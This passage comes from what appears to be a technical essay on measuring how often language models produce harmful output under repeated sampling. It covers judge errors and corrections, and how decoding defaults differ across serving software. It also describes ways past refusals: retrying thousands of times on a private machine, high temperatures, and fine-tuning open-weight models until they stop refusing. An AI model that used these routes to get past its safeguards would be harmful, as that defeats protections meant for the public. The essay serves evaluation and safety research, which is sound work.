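Every figure in the table is for a perfectly safe model. To keep the share below 5% at 10,000 samples, the judge could misjudge only about one safe response in 200,000.

When the model does produce harm and the judge catches all of it, a prompt avoids being counted only if no response is harmful and the judge makes no mistake:

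$$1 - R_{\text{observed}} = (1 - R_k)(1-a)^k$$

We can apply this formula to the 10,000-sample results from Angell and colleagues. Their safest model, Olmo 3 7B, gave at least one flagged response to 17.9% of requests. If all of those flags were mistakes, spread evenly across requests, the judge's false positive rate would be about 0.002% per response. With the same rate on the other models, the true figure would be 68.3% instead of 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 11.2% instead of 27.1% for Phi-4. Errors at that rate could therefore account for most of Phi-4's score but little of Llama's.

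The calculation can't rule out a higher error rate on Llama's responses, since one model's style may be harder to classify than another's. Unless someone has read the flagged responses, much of a rate based on 10,000 samples may come from the judge's mistakes, especially when the rate is low.

Judge errors can also distort importance sampling estimates. In the earlier example, the target gave a safe response 99.98% of the time and the proposal did so 60% of the time, so a safe response has a weight of about 1.7. If the judge labelled one refusal among 100 draws as harmful, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to the estimate, when the true harm probability is 0.02%.

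### Missed harm and errors that cluster

Judges also miss harmful responses. If $s$ is the judge's sensitivity and $p$ is the prompt's harm probability, the chance that the judge flags one response is

$$q = s\,p + a(1-p)$$

If each response has a 5% chance of being harmful, a judge with 80% sensitivity and no false positives flags 4% of responses. Sampling one response per prompt therefore understates the harm rate by a fifth. Over ten responses, the chance of at least one flag is 34%, while the chance of at least one harmful response is 40%. Over 100 responses, the two figures are 98.3% and 99.4%. The gap narrows because the judge has to flag only one harmful response, and larger samples contain more of them on average.

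When harm is rare, using a judge with 80% sensitivity has about the same effect as drawing a fifth fewer samples. In the Beta(0.1, 1.9) population, that lowers the measured rate after 100 attempts from 34.5% to about 33%. A false positive rate of 0.5% would instead raise it to 60%. An evaluator who draws many samples should therefore usually prefer a judge with few false positives, even if it misses some harm. The exception is a judge that always misses one kind of harm, such as dangerous chemistry written in technical language, because it will miss that kind in further samples too.

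False positives can cluster too. If the judge has a different false positive rate $a_i$ on each of $n$ prompts, the share of prompts it wrongly flags becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-a_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses on average, but all the errors come from 1% of the prompts, where it flags half of the safe responses. After 100 samples per prompt, it has wrongly flagged 1% of prompts, compared with 39% if every prompt had the same 0.5% error rate. As with harm itself, the same average raises the at-least-one rate far less when it comes from a few prompts.

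Clustered errors are harder to recognise, however. For example, a judge may misread half of a model's safe responses to a request for a villain's speech in a novel. With 50 of 100 responses flagged, the prompt then looks like a consistent failure of the model. The formula $1-(1-a)^k$ gives the highest share of wrongly flagged prompts for a given average error rate, so an evaluator who knows only the average can use it as an upper bound.

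### How accurate judges are

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses. One was the HarmBench classifier, which was trained for the task, and the other three were small chat models given a short grading instruction. The last two columns below are calculated from the precision, sensitivity and accuracy that Gao reports.

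| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Responses labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3% |

The annotators considered about 45% of the responses harmful. The two Qwen judges seem to flag safe responses rarely, but a judge with a false positive rate of 0.9% would still flag 60% of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 100 samples. Gao didn't tune the grading instruction, so better wording might have improved the three chat models' grading.

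The chat models also switched 39% to 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts to "safe" when Gao put an apologetic refusal in front of the same text, while the classifier switched 0.4% of its verdicts. Real responses can take this form, since a model may begin by refusing and then help anyway.

These error rates don't apply to other tests. The safe responses in a validation set are often difficult cases, whereas most responses in an ordinary safety test are plain refusals. Chao and colleagues found a false positive rate of 26.8% for the same HarmBench classifier on a set of 200 jailbreak prompts with responses and 100 harmless requests that look harmful. The rate was high largely because the classifier made mistakes on the harmless requests. They chose Llama 3 70B as the judge for JailbreakBench partly because it had fewer false positives, and accepted that it might understate attack success.

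Readers also need to check what a paper means by "false positive rate". The standard definition is the share of safe responses that the judge flags, but some writers use the term for the share of flagged responses that are safe, which is one minus the precision. Both happen to be about 16% for the HarmBench classifier in Gao's data. Suppose 10,000 responses include 100 harmful ones, and the judge has a false positive rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 80%. It flags 80 harmful responses and about 50 safe ones, so 38% of its flags are wrong.

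The judge in that example labels 99.3% of all responses correctly, but only 62% of the responses it flags are harmful. If a safer model produced ten harmful responses instead of 100, this precision would fall to 14% with the same judge. Precision measured on one model therefore can't be applied to a safer one.

### Why one study found judges close to guessing

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open-weight models to 100 HarmBench requests, sent plainly or with one of several attack methods. They tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. The HarmBench classifier was correct on about 45% of one model's answers to plain requests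 and 58% of another's.

Changing the score at which a response counts as harmful didn't help. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Much of this result comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. To save labelling effort, they first ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only the responses it flagged. The set therefore leaves out the ordinary refusals that judges handle easily. Another judge that shared all of StrongREJECT's mistakes would flag every response in the balanced set and be right exactly half the time. The study is good evidence that a second judge may add little once the first has flagged a response. It can't show a judge's accuracy on a whole test, or its sensitivity, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag.

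The paper doesn't make clear how often StrongREJECT itself was right. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. Either the counts or the percentages are swapped, so the precision is either 22% or 78%. The paper also says that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises, which fits 22%. Anyone who wants to use the figure would need to count the labels in the published dataset.

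Audits of less selective samples give much higher agreement. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges that performed poorly in Schwinn and colleagues' study, matched the consensus of two human raters on 92 of 97 responses. All five errors were false positives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found 89.0% agreement between a set-up of three automated evaluators and 600 human labels. But the evaluators missed 23.6% of the truly harmful responses, including 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber security, so a single sensitivity figure doesn't fit every topic.

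These results are compatible. A judge can be right about nearly all the responses in a test and still be unreliable on those it flags. The at-least-one-in-k rate depends on the flagged responses, so an evaluator reporting it needs to know the judge's precision in that run.

### How much the choice of judge matters

In the 100-sample test by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, the success rate for Llama 2 7B was 100% when judged by the refusal-phrase check, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the language model. With one response per request, all three judges gave a rate of 0%. Judges that agree on single responses can therefore disagree widely when each request is sampled many times.

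The classifier's 80% and the language model's 50% aren't strictly comparable, because the classifier judged one response per request, chosen by a separate scoring model, while the language model scored all 100 and kept the highest score. One author's informal reading gave 42%, only about four requests fewer than the language model's 50%. The small gap suggests many of the language model's positives were real, but the author had no written criteria, so 42% isn't a precise reference value.

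Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label 35,005 responses as refusals, partial help or full compliance. They agreed on 89.1%, but they would have agreed on about 71% by chance because both labelled most responses as refusals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

The disagreements were one-sided. Claude labeled 2,915 responses as full compliance, and Llama labeled 1,955. Llama labeled 940 of Claude's 2,915 as refusals, but Claude labeled only six of Llama's 1,955 as refusals. An evaluator who counted a prompt as answered after a single "full compliance" label could therefore get quite different results from the two judges, despite their high agreement.

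When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the share of prompts with inconsistent labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The difference doesn't measure the judges' errors, because both judges may agree on a wrong label, and borderline responses may be the ones where the model varies.

### Judges that change their minds

A language model used as a judge can give the same text different labels. Larsen used Claude as the judge and left it at its default temperature of 1.0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical greedy responses to 643 prompts, and Claude labeled those responses inconsistently for one prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical greedy responses to 154 prompts, and Claude was inconsistent on nine. Across all temperatures, Claude gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen responses.

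Random errors from the judge's own decoding are especially damaging over many samples. If a judge at temperature 1.0 has a 0.1% chance of labelling an obvious refusal harmful, it will probably mislabel at least one of 1,000 such refusals. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes these errors because the judge always chooses the more probable label, in this case "safe". It doesn't help where the wrong label is more probable, and small numerical differences between runs can still change the verdict when the labels are almost equally probable.

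Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested the effect of judge temperature with two versions of Llama Guard 3. They counted an attack prompt as successful only if the judge gave a harmful verdict in every one of up to ten evaluations. With the judge at temperature 0, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave the same success rates as requiring one. Raising the judge's temperature to 1.0 lowered the rates by 15 to 54 percentage points in the 11 set-ups, with the largest fall from 86% to 32%.

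Their introduction describes the same 54 points as an increase in the success rate from a single evaluation. The detailed results support only a fall, which comes from requiring all ten verdicts to be harmful. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row. If one harmful verdict in ten were enough, judge noise would raise the success rate instead, and a response that the judge calls harmful 10% of the time would count as harmful 65% of the time. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved a run's score by ten points.

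An evaluator should therefore set the judge's temperature explicitly to 0 where possible. If the provider doesn't allow that, averaging several verdicts on each response is safer than counting a response as harmful if any one verdict flags it.

Judge models can also refuse to process harmful text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used a judge without safety training to avoid errors from such refusals. Evaluators who use an ordinary chat model as the judge should count unusable verdicts separately, because a harness might otherwise record them as "safe" verdicts.

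### Do the gains from repeated sampling survive correction?

The case for drawing many samples would be much weaker if most of the extra successes were false positives. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues tested this in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). Two people graded 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, some from greedy decoding and some from sampled runs with only one flagged response. A prompt is most likely to be wrongly counted as a success when only one response is flagged.

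The judge's precision was 59% for the greedy responses and 54% for the single flags, so almost half of its flags were wrong in both groups, and the error rate was only slightly higher in the riskier one. Beyer and colleagues corrected the success rates for 20 combinations of model and attack method. In one combination, the rate with 50 samples fell only from 96% to 95%, because most requests had several flagged responses and at least one was probably harmful. The single-response rate for the same combination fell from 71% to 57%.

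The corrected single-response rates are too high. For example, multiplying 71% by the stated precision of 59% gives 42%, which is below the reported rate. Using 59% throughout would make the gains from sampling larger. The correction for 50 samples also assumes that the judge's mistakes on one request are independent. If the judge misreads all the flagged responses to a request for the same reason, several flags are no more reliable than one.

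A harsher correction assumes that the judge's flags on a request are either all right or all wrong, and that 54% of the requests with any flagged response really produced harm. The 96% then falls to 52%, which is still above 42%. The rate for 50 samples stays higher than the single-response rate in all 20 combinations, provided that the same precision applies to each. The judge's errors inflated the absolute rates considerably, but they don't account for all of the increase from repeated sampling.

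In an example from Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that relies on heavy sampling had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. Multiplying is appropriate if each request counts as a success because of a single flagged response. It lowers the rate too much if a request has several flagged responses and the judge's mistakes are independent, so the size of the reversal depends partly on the choice of correction.

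### Correcting the rate per response

The most general correction starts from the share of responses that the judge flags. If that share is $q$, solving the earlier equation for the harm rate gives

$$\hat p = \frac{q-a}{s-a}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test is imperfect. If the judge flags 1.2% of responses and has a false positive rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected average harm rate is 0.7/79.5, or about 0.9%.

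The evaluator has to apply this correction before calculating any at-least-one rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of a perfectly safe model's responses. With 100 samples per prompt, it flags at least one response for 39% of prompts. Correcting the 0.5% gives zero, but correcting the 39% gives 49%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected figure.

The corrected average still can't be raised to a power. Instead, the evaluator can build the judge's errors into the beta-binomial model. For a prompt with harm probability $p_i$, the judge now flags a response with probability

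$$q_i = a + (s-a)\,p_i$$

Software can find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit the counts of flagged responses, using numerical integration because the simple beta-binomial formula no longer applies. The at-least-one-in-k rate then follows from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before. This version assumes that the judge has the same false positive rate on every prompt. If its errors cluster on certain prompts, the fit will count those prompts as harmful.

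Uncertainty about $a$ is the main limit on this correction. Suppose a person has confirmed that 1,000 responses are safe, and the judge flags five of them. The estimated false positive rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If the judge flags 1.2% of responses in the real test, the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.3%. The formula can also give a negative result, which means the judge's errors can account for every flag.

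Errors in the estimated false positive rate matter more as the number of samples grows. In the earlier Beta(0.1, 1.9) population, a false positive rate of 0.5% raised the at-least-one-in-100 rate from 34.5% to 60%. An evaluator who believed the false positive rate was 0.3% would correct the 60% only to 46%, while one who believed it was 0.7% would correct it to 20%. At 10,000 samples, the evaluator would have to know the false positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. No realistic validation set can measure it that precisely, so someone has to read the flagged responses.

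### Correcting with precision

If a person reads a random sample of the flagged responses and finds that a share $\pi$ of them are harmful, the chance that a prompt with $K$ flagged responses really produced harm is

$$1-(1-\pi)^K$$

The corrected at-least-one rate is the average of this value over all prompts, counting prompts with no flagged responses as zero. The table uses the 54% that Beyer and colleagues measured and the lower of the two possible figures from Schwinn and colleagues.

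| Flagged responses to the prompt | Precision 54% | Precision 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 22% |
| 2 | 79% | 39% |
| 3 | 90% | 53% |
| 5 | 98% | 71% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 92% |

Gao recommends the simpler correction in the first row of the table, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. Neither version recovers the harm that the judge missed. In Gao's data, multiplication lowers the HarmBench classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the annotators' 45%, but it moves Qwen2.5 7B's 8% even further below the true rate.

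The precision in the formula with $K$ has to come from the same model, prompts, settings and judge, because the formula fails badly with a value from another test. With 1,000 samples per prompt and a false positive rate of 0.5%, a perfectly safe model gets about five flagged responses per prompt. An evaluator who used the 54% from another test would conclude that nearly every prompt had produced a harmful response, although the precision in that run is zero.

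The judge's precision may still differ between prompts. Suppose it is right about every flagged response to half the prompts and wrong about every one to the other half, and both halves have the same number of flagged responses. Its average precision is then 50%. If we treat its errors as independent, a prompt with five flagged responses appears to have a 97% chance of at least one harmful response, but the true figure is 50%. Reading two or three flagged responses from each of several prompts will show whether the mistakes cluster by prompt.

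### Reading every flagged response

The best way to correct the at-least-one rate is to read the flagged responses, which often takes less work than it seems. If a test has 300 prompts with 20 responses each, and the judge flags 40 of the 6,000 responses, a person can read all 40 in an afternoon. When a prompt has many flagged responses, the reader can start with the ones the judge scored highest and stop at the first that is clearly harmful, because one is enough to count the prompt.

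The same work measures the false positive rate. If 25 of the 40 flagged responses are safe, the judge made 25 mistakes on about 5,985 safe responses, a rate of 0.4%. This assumes that nearly all the unflagged responses are safe.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, with up to 10,000 samples per request. They reviewed every response their grader flagged and reclassified the false positives. But they had stopped sampling each request once the grader flagged a response. If the reviewers then rejected that response, the request counted as a failure, even though further sampling might have produced a harmful one. This made the success rate level off for some models, and Hughes and colleagues warn that the plateau wrongly suggests a limit. An evaluator can avoid the problem by collecting all $k$ responses before the review, or by resuming sampling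 whenever a reviewer rejects a flagged response.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and these add up over many samples. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, two raters agreed on whether the model had complied for 89.0% of responses. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the judge's false positives, a prompt with ten false positives has a 40% chance of having at least one confirmed. A second reader should therefore check any response on which a prompt's result depends. Reviewers also need a written standard, because studies may differ on whether a response with one relevant fact counts as harmful.

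To find harm that the judge missed, the evaluator has to read unflagged responses, but a random sample of them gives only a weak guarantee. If the evaluator samples 300 of the 5,960 unflagged responses and all are safe, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 1% on the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. That is about 60 responses, four times the 15 that the reviewer confirmed. The evaluator can find missed harm more efficiently by reading responses that scored just below the judge's threshold, but responses chosen this way can't be used to estimate sensitivity without weighting.

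### Adding a second judge or requiring several flags

When there are too many flagged responses to read, a second judge can check them first. If two judges each have a false positive rate of 0.5% and their errors are independent, both will flag the same safe response 0.0025% of the time. With 1,000 samples per prompt, they would wrongly flag 2.5% of safe prompts, instead of the 99% that one judge would flag alone. Requiring both judges to agree reduces sensitivity, but this usually has little effect when each prompt is sampled many times.

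However, the two judges' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the second judge repeats just 30% of the first one's mistakes, the share of wrongly flagged prompts is 78%. Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges' mistakes overlapped strongly. When three of the judges all got a response wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. The judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, so agreement between judges can't replace human labels. A second judge is most useful for deciding which responses people should read first.

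Schwinn and colleagues also offer a smaller benchmark of 41 requests that judges handle more consistently. It raises the judges' average accuracy from below 60% to 70%, but it doesn't measure the model's behaviour on the difficult requests it leaves out.

Another option is to count a prompt as harmful only if the judge flags several responses. This reduces false positives, but it also hides the rare harm that repeated sampling is meant to find. The table assumes 100 samples per prompt, a 0.5% false positive rate on the safe prompt, and a judge that makes no mistakes on the harmful one.

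| Flags required | Perfectly safe prompt counted as harmful | Prompt with 1% harm probability counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 63% |
| 2 | 9% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 8% |

The required number would also have to rise with the number of samples. At 1,000 samples per prompt, the judge would flag at least three responses for 88% of prompts whose responses are all safe. The rule also does not protect against clustered errors, since some prompts lead the judge to wrongly flag many responses. An evaluator can still use the number of flags to plan the review. Prompts with one or two flagged responses need the most careful reading, because they include both the judge's isolated mistakes and the model's rarest failures.

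## Assessing an open-weight model whose users choose the settings

A company that hosts its own model can fix the temperature, limit retries, filter answers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the model's parameters, it loses these controls over every copy that other people run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight reasoning models, states that open models carry a different kind of risk partly because OpenAI can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release.

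An evaluator can't test every combination of settings that users might choose, but can find out the default settings and then consider who changes them and why.

### The settings people get by default

vLLM runs mostly on servers, while llama.cpp and Ollama are popular on personal computers. The table gives the values that each program uses when neither the user nor the model's publisher has set any. The temperature for vLLM comes from vLLM's *sampling params*, the llama.cpp values from the manual page Debian's *llama-server*, and the last column from Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*.

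| Setting | vLLM | llama.cpp | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top-k | off | 40 | 40 |
| Top-p | off | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Min-p | off | 0.05 | off |

vLLM loads the model's generation file unless the user starts the server with `--generation-config vllm`, so the publisher's values often replace the software's defaults. If that file contains the values recommended for Qwen3, someone who serves the model with vLLM gets temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. The same model runs at temperature 0.8 in llama.cpp or Ollama if its package contains no settings. A developer who tests Qwen3 only at the recommended values therefore misses settings that some users run.

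Packages can also contain settings that the original developer never chose. An Ollama package can set any decoding value, add a system prompt and define the chat template. A change to llama.cpp by taronaeo (2025) lets a model file include recommended sampling values, which apply unless the user overrides them. llama.cpp also supports a separate preset file in a model's online repository, which can set temperature, top-k and top-p. Two people who download the same model from different publishers may therefore run it with different settings, even if neither has changed any.

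The compression can differ too. When a llama.cpp user downloads a model by name without choosing a version, the program looks for a 4-bit version first. If the developer tested the model in a 16-bit format, these users may be running a version whose refusals no one has measured.

### Why identical numbers can mean different settings

Programs also apply the rules in different orders. By default, llama.cpp applies top-k, top-p and min-p first and temperature last, so truncation acts on the model's original probabilities. In the two-token example, where compliance had a 3% chance, raising the temperature to 1.5 increased that chance to about 9% even with top-p at 0.95. With the same settings in llama.cpp's default order, the chance would be zero, because top-p removes the compliant token before temperature can make it more likely.

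Suppose instead that, at temperature 1.0 without truncation, a model has an 8% chance of answering a harmful request with a compliant first token, and that the only other possible first token begins a refusal. The table assumes that vLLM applies temperature before truncation. The result for Ollama is the same in either order.

| Program and settings | Chance of starting to comply |
|---|---|
| vLLM, its own defaults | 8% |
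| llama.cpp, its own defaults | 4.5% |
| Ollama, its own defaults | 0 |
| vLLM, Qwen3's recommended values | 0 |
| llama.cpp, Qwen3's recommended values | 1.7% |

The last two rows have the same temperature, top-p and top-k. In vLLM, the low temperature raises the refusal token's probability to 98%, so top-p at 0.95 discards the alternative. llama.cpp applies top-p before temperature, when the refusal token's probability is still 92%, so it keeps both tokens. An evaluator therefore has to report the program as well as the settings, and the results of a sweep on one program may not hold for users of another. The zeros apply only to the first token.

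A software update can also change the settings. vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, an example script for an older version, explains that vLLM ignored the publisher's file by default to stay consistent with earlier versions. vLLM now loads the file by default. The difference was large for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, whose file in early 2025 set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. Setting top-k to 1 leaves only the most probable token, so the model decodes greedily at any temperature. An evaluator who swept the temperature on a server that loaded this file, without also setting top-k and top-p, would have found no effect and might have reported that the model's refusals were stable.

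### People who keep the defaults

For users who keep the default settings, the right measure is the average harm rate in each common set-up. The evaluator can run the same prompts on vLLM with the publisher's settings file, and on llama.cpp and Ollama with the packages people download, including the 4-bit versions. Reporting these rates separately is better than averaging them, because nobody knows how many people use each program.

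The limit on response length needs care because llama.cpp and Ollama set none by default. A person running the model at home sees the whole answer, including any harmful part that a benchmark's limit would have cut off.

With some open-weight reasoning models, anyone running the model privately can also read its intermediate reasoning. OpenAI did not train the gpt-oss models to keep their reasoning within its content policies, and it advises developers not to show that reasoning to users unfiltered. The judge should therefore label the reasoning as well as the answer, and the evaluator should report the two results separately.

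Users also choose the reasoning effort. A line in the system prompt sets it to low, medium or high for the gpt-oss models. OpenAI reports capability benchmark scores at all three levels, but doesn't state which level it used in its tests of disallowed content. A model that reasons for longer might recognise a harmful request more reliably, or might write out more harmful detail before refusing. An evaluator can test this by running the same prompts at low and high effort.

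### People who change settings for style

A fiction writer with no interest in harmful content may raise the temperature to get less predictable prose. Truncation rules such as min-p have made this more practical by keeping the text coherent at temperatures that used to produce gibberish.

Howard and colleagues measured how refusals change at these temperatures. They gave seven open-weight models, including recent Qwen and Gemma releases, 2,650 prompts from three test sets and recorded which ones each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 2.0, with truncation fixed for each model. On average, 91.9% of the sampled responses to the refused prompts were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84% to 98% across models.

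The remaining 8.1% includes gibberish, so it overstates how often the models complied. A more useful figure is the share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts, which ranged from 14.5% to 38.2%. If every attempt had an independent 8.1% chance of not being refused, about 57% of prompts would have gotten at least one non-refusal in ten attempts. The lower observed shares suggest that non-refusals are concentrated in some prompts, though excluding gibberish also lowers these shares.

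These results show that a refusal under greedy decoding is weak evidence about what the same model will do for someone who uses a high temperature. They don't give a harm rate, because the test sets include harmless requests that look dangerous, and a model that stops refusing those has improved. The responses were also limited to 128 tokens.

To test for these users, the evaluator should run the model at the highest temperature that still produces readable text, with a truncation rule that a writer would plausibly choose. The evaluator should also use the same program as those writers, because the order in which llama.cpp applies temperature and truncation may weaken the effect of temperature.

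Howard and colleagues also propose a partial remedy. Their software first decodes greedily to check whether the model would refuse, and samples at the high temperature only if it would not. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. A company that serves an open-weight model can add this check, but the model's developer can't make every user install it.

### People who retry until the model answers

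A hosted service can slow down or suspend someone who sends the same harmful request all day, but someone running the model on a private computer can use a short script to send it thousands of times overnight. The table shows the effect for a prompt with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful response |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
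| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

At 300 tokens per response and 50 tokens per second, 10,000 attempts take about 17 hours on a machine that handles one request at a time. A server that batches requests could finish much sooner. A measured safe-response rate of 99.99% on a prompt can therefore mean little protection against one person with a graphics card who is willing to keep sampling.

This person need not change any settings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran their 100-sample test of Llama 2 7B at Ollama's default temperature. They chose it because it was ordinary, rather than raised to provoke harmful answers.

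They list the seed as 0, which is also Ollama's documented default. According to Ollama's reference, setting a specific seed makes the model produce the same text for the same prompt. The responses must have varied anyway, because the success rate rose with more attempts, but anyone who repeats the test in Ollama should set a new seed for each attempt.

Direct sampling can't show that a model is safe against this user. To establish with 95% confidence that a prompt has less than a 5% chance of producing harm in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about 584,000 responses to it, all of them safe. With a thousand safe responses, the evaluator could only conclude that the chance of harm per attempt is below about 0.3%, and at a rate just under that, harm is nearly certain over 10,000 attempts.

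Because the model's parameters are public, the evaluator can instead use the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues. The evaluator can then plot the probability of at least one unsafe response in k samples against k, and mark the value of k beyond which there is no direct evidence.

The right value of $k$ depends on what happens after a failed attempt, because retrying is less useful when failures have consequences. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the success rate of gpt-oss-120b on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. They point out that someone searching public code for weaknesses on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

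### People who fine-tune the model

Fine-tuning can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI further trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost no unsafe prompts, while keeping its score on a difficult science test. Changing the decoding settings of such a model can do little to weaken its refusals further. Some users don't even need to do the training themselves, because anyone can download "uncensored" versions of other open models that people have already published.

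The risk from this user depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyber security, and compared them with other open models and with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

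The biology version was generally the strongest of the open models. In the main comparison, it scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the others. The cyber version scored below o3 throughout. On simulated networks that took several steps to break into, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High", and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

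The evaluation organisation METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method from outside OpenAI and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked urgent. The remaining weakness is mostly that the tests may not have brought out the models' full capabilities. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison understates what those can do. They also say that better tools, more training data or restoring the biology documents removed before training might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than their tests showed.

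Sampling still affects the results of such a study. Wallace and colleagues gave the models 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, and some of the error bars on their tests were several points wide. They call the bars for the cyber tests 95% intervals but say they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of resampled results, which makes them 90% intervals. They also resampled only the attempts at each challenge, so the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges. Taking a majority vote over several answers didn't improve the biology scores, and none of the methods added for the cyber tests, including extra sampling at each step, raised scores by more than four points.

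Fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, as Fraser and colleagues found. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own product should repeat the refusal tests on its version, because the original developer's results no longer apply.

### Is a decoding sweep worth running if anyone can fine-tune?

Wallace and colleagues argue that refusal tests have a basic flaw for open-weight models because they examine only the released version, which determined attackers can modify. On this view, a release decision should rest on the worst the model can do after fine-tuning. A sweep that finds the rate of harmful responses rising from 2% to 5% at a high temperature would add little, since an attacker can get close to 100% by other means.

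Testing a range of decoding settings matters for users who will probably never fine-tune a model, such as a shopkeeper running a chatbot or a teenager with a gaming computer. They may not know that the model's temperature changed with the last update. Developers also continue to publish refusal rates as evidence of safety, and readers can't judge what such a rate covers unless someone has measured how it changes with the settings.

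Much of the disagreement comes down to how many harmful requests go to modified versions. Let $w$ be that share, $f$ the harm rate of the modified versions and $p$ the harm rate of the original. The overall rate is

$$w f + (1-w)\,p$$

Suppose $f$ is 95% and a high temperature raises $p$ from 2% to 5%. If $w$, the share of harmful requests that go to modified versions, is 10%, the overall rate rises from 11.3% to 14.0%, and most of the harm comes from fine-tuning at either temperature. If $w$ is 0.1%, the overall rate rises from 2.1% to 5.1%, and the temperature matters far more. Nobody can observe $w$ directly, because people run these models on private computers without reporting their use. People who want harmful answers have a reason to look for modified versions, so $w$ is probably higher than the share of all users who have one.

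The share probably also varies with the kind of harm. Someone planning a biological attack has a strong motive to remove the refusals, and a single success could be catastrophic. For that risk, Wallace and colleagues are right that a refusal rate, at any setting, is weak evidence of whether release is safe. Someone who asks for self-harm instructions late at night will probably use whatever version is already installed, so the default settings can affect what happens.

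A sweep can also help developers choose a model's default settings and show deployers which changes make it less safe, uses that the worst-case argument overlooks. Developers can't control the settings, but they can influence them through the generation file and the model's documentation. If a model is clearly safer at temperature 0.6 than at 1.0 and works just as well, the developer can ship 0.6 as the default, and vLLM users will get it unless they override it. The capability test should come before the sweep and decide whether to release the model at all.

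### What developers disclose and what official bodies expect

The gpt-oss model card reports the share of responses that OpenAI's automated graders did not find unsafe. For requests about non-violent illicit activity, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.000 on an older set of prompts and 0.692 on a harder set closer to real conversations. The sections that report these scores give no error bars and don't state the temperature, truncation rule or number of responses per prompt, so readers have to guess how the responses were sampled.

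A score of 1.000 is especially hard to interpret without the number of prompts. If the category had 100 prompts, the true harm rate for such requests could be as high as 3%. OpenAI says its recent models score too close to the maximum on the older set for it to show further progress.

The card gives more detail on the tests of the fine-tuned model, including the assumed attacker, the type of training and the use of the highest reasoning effort. This fits OpenAI's view that capability after fine-tuning matters more in deciding whether to release the model. But the card doesn't give a company that wants to deploy the ordinary model enough information to reproduce the refusal rates.

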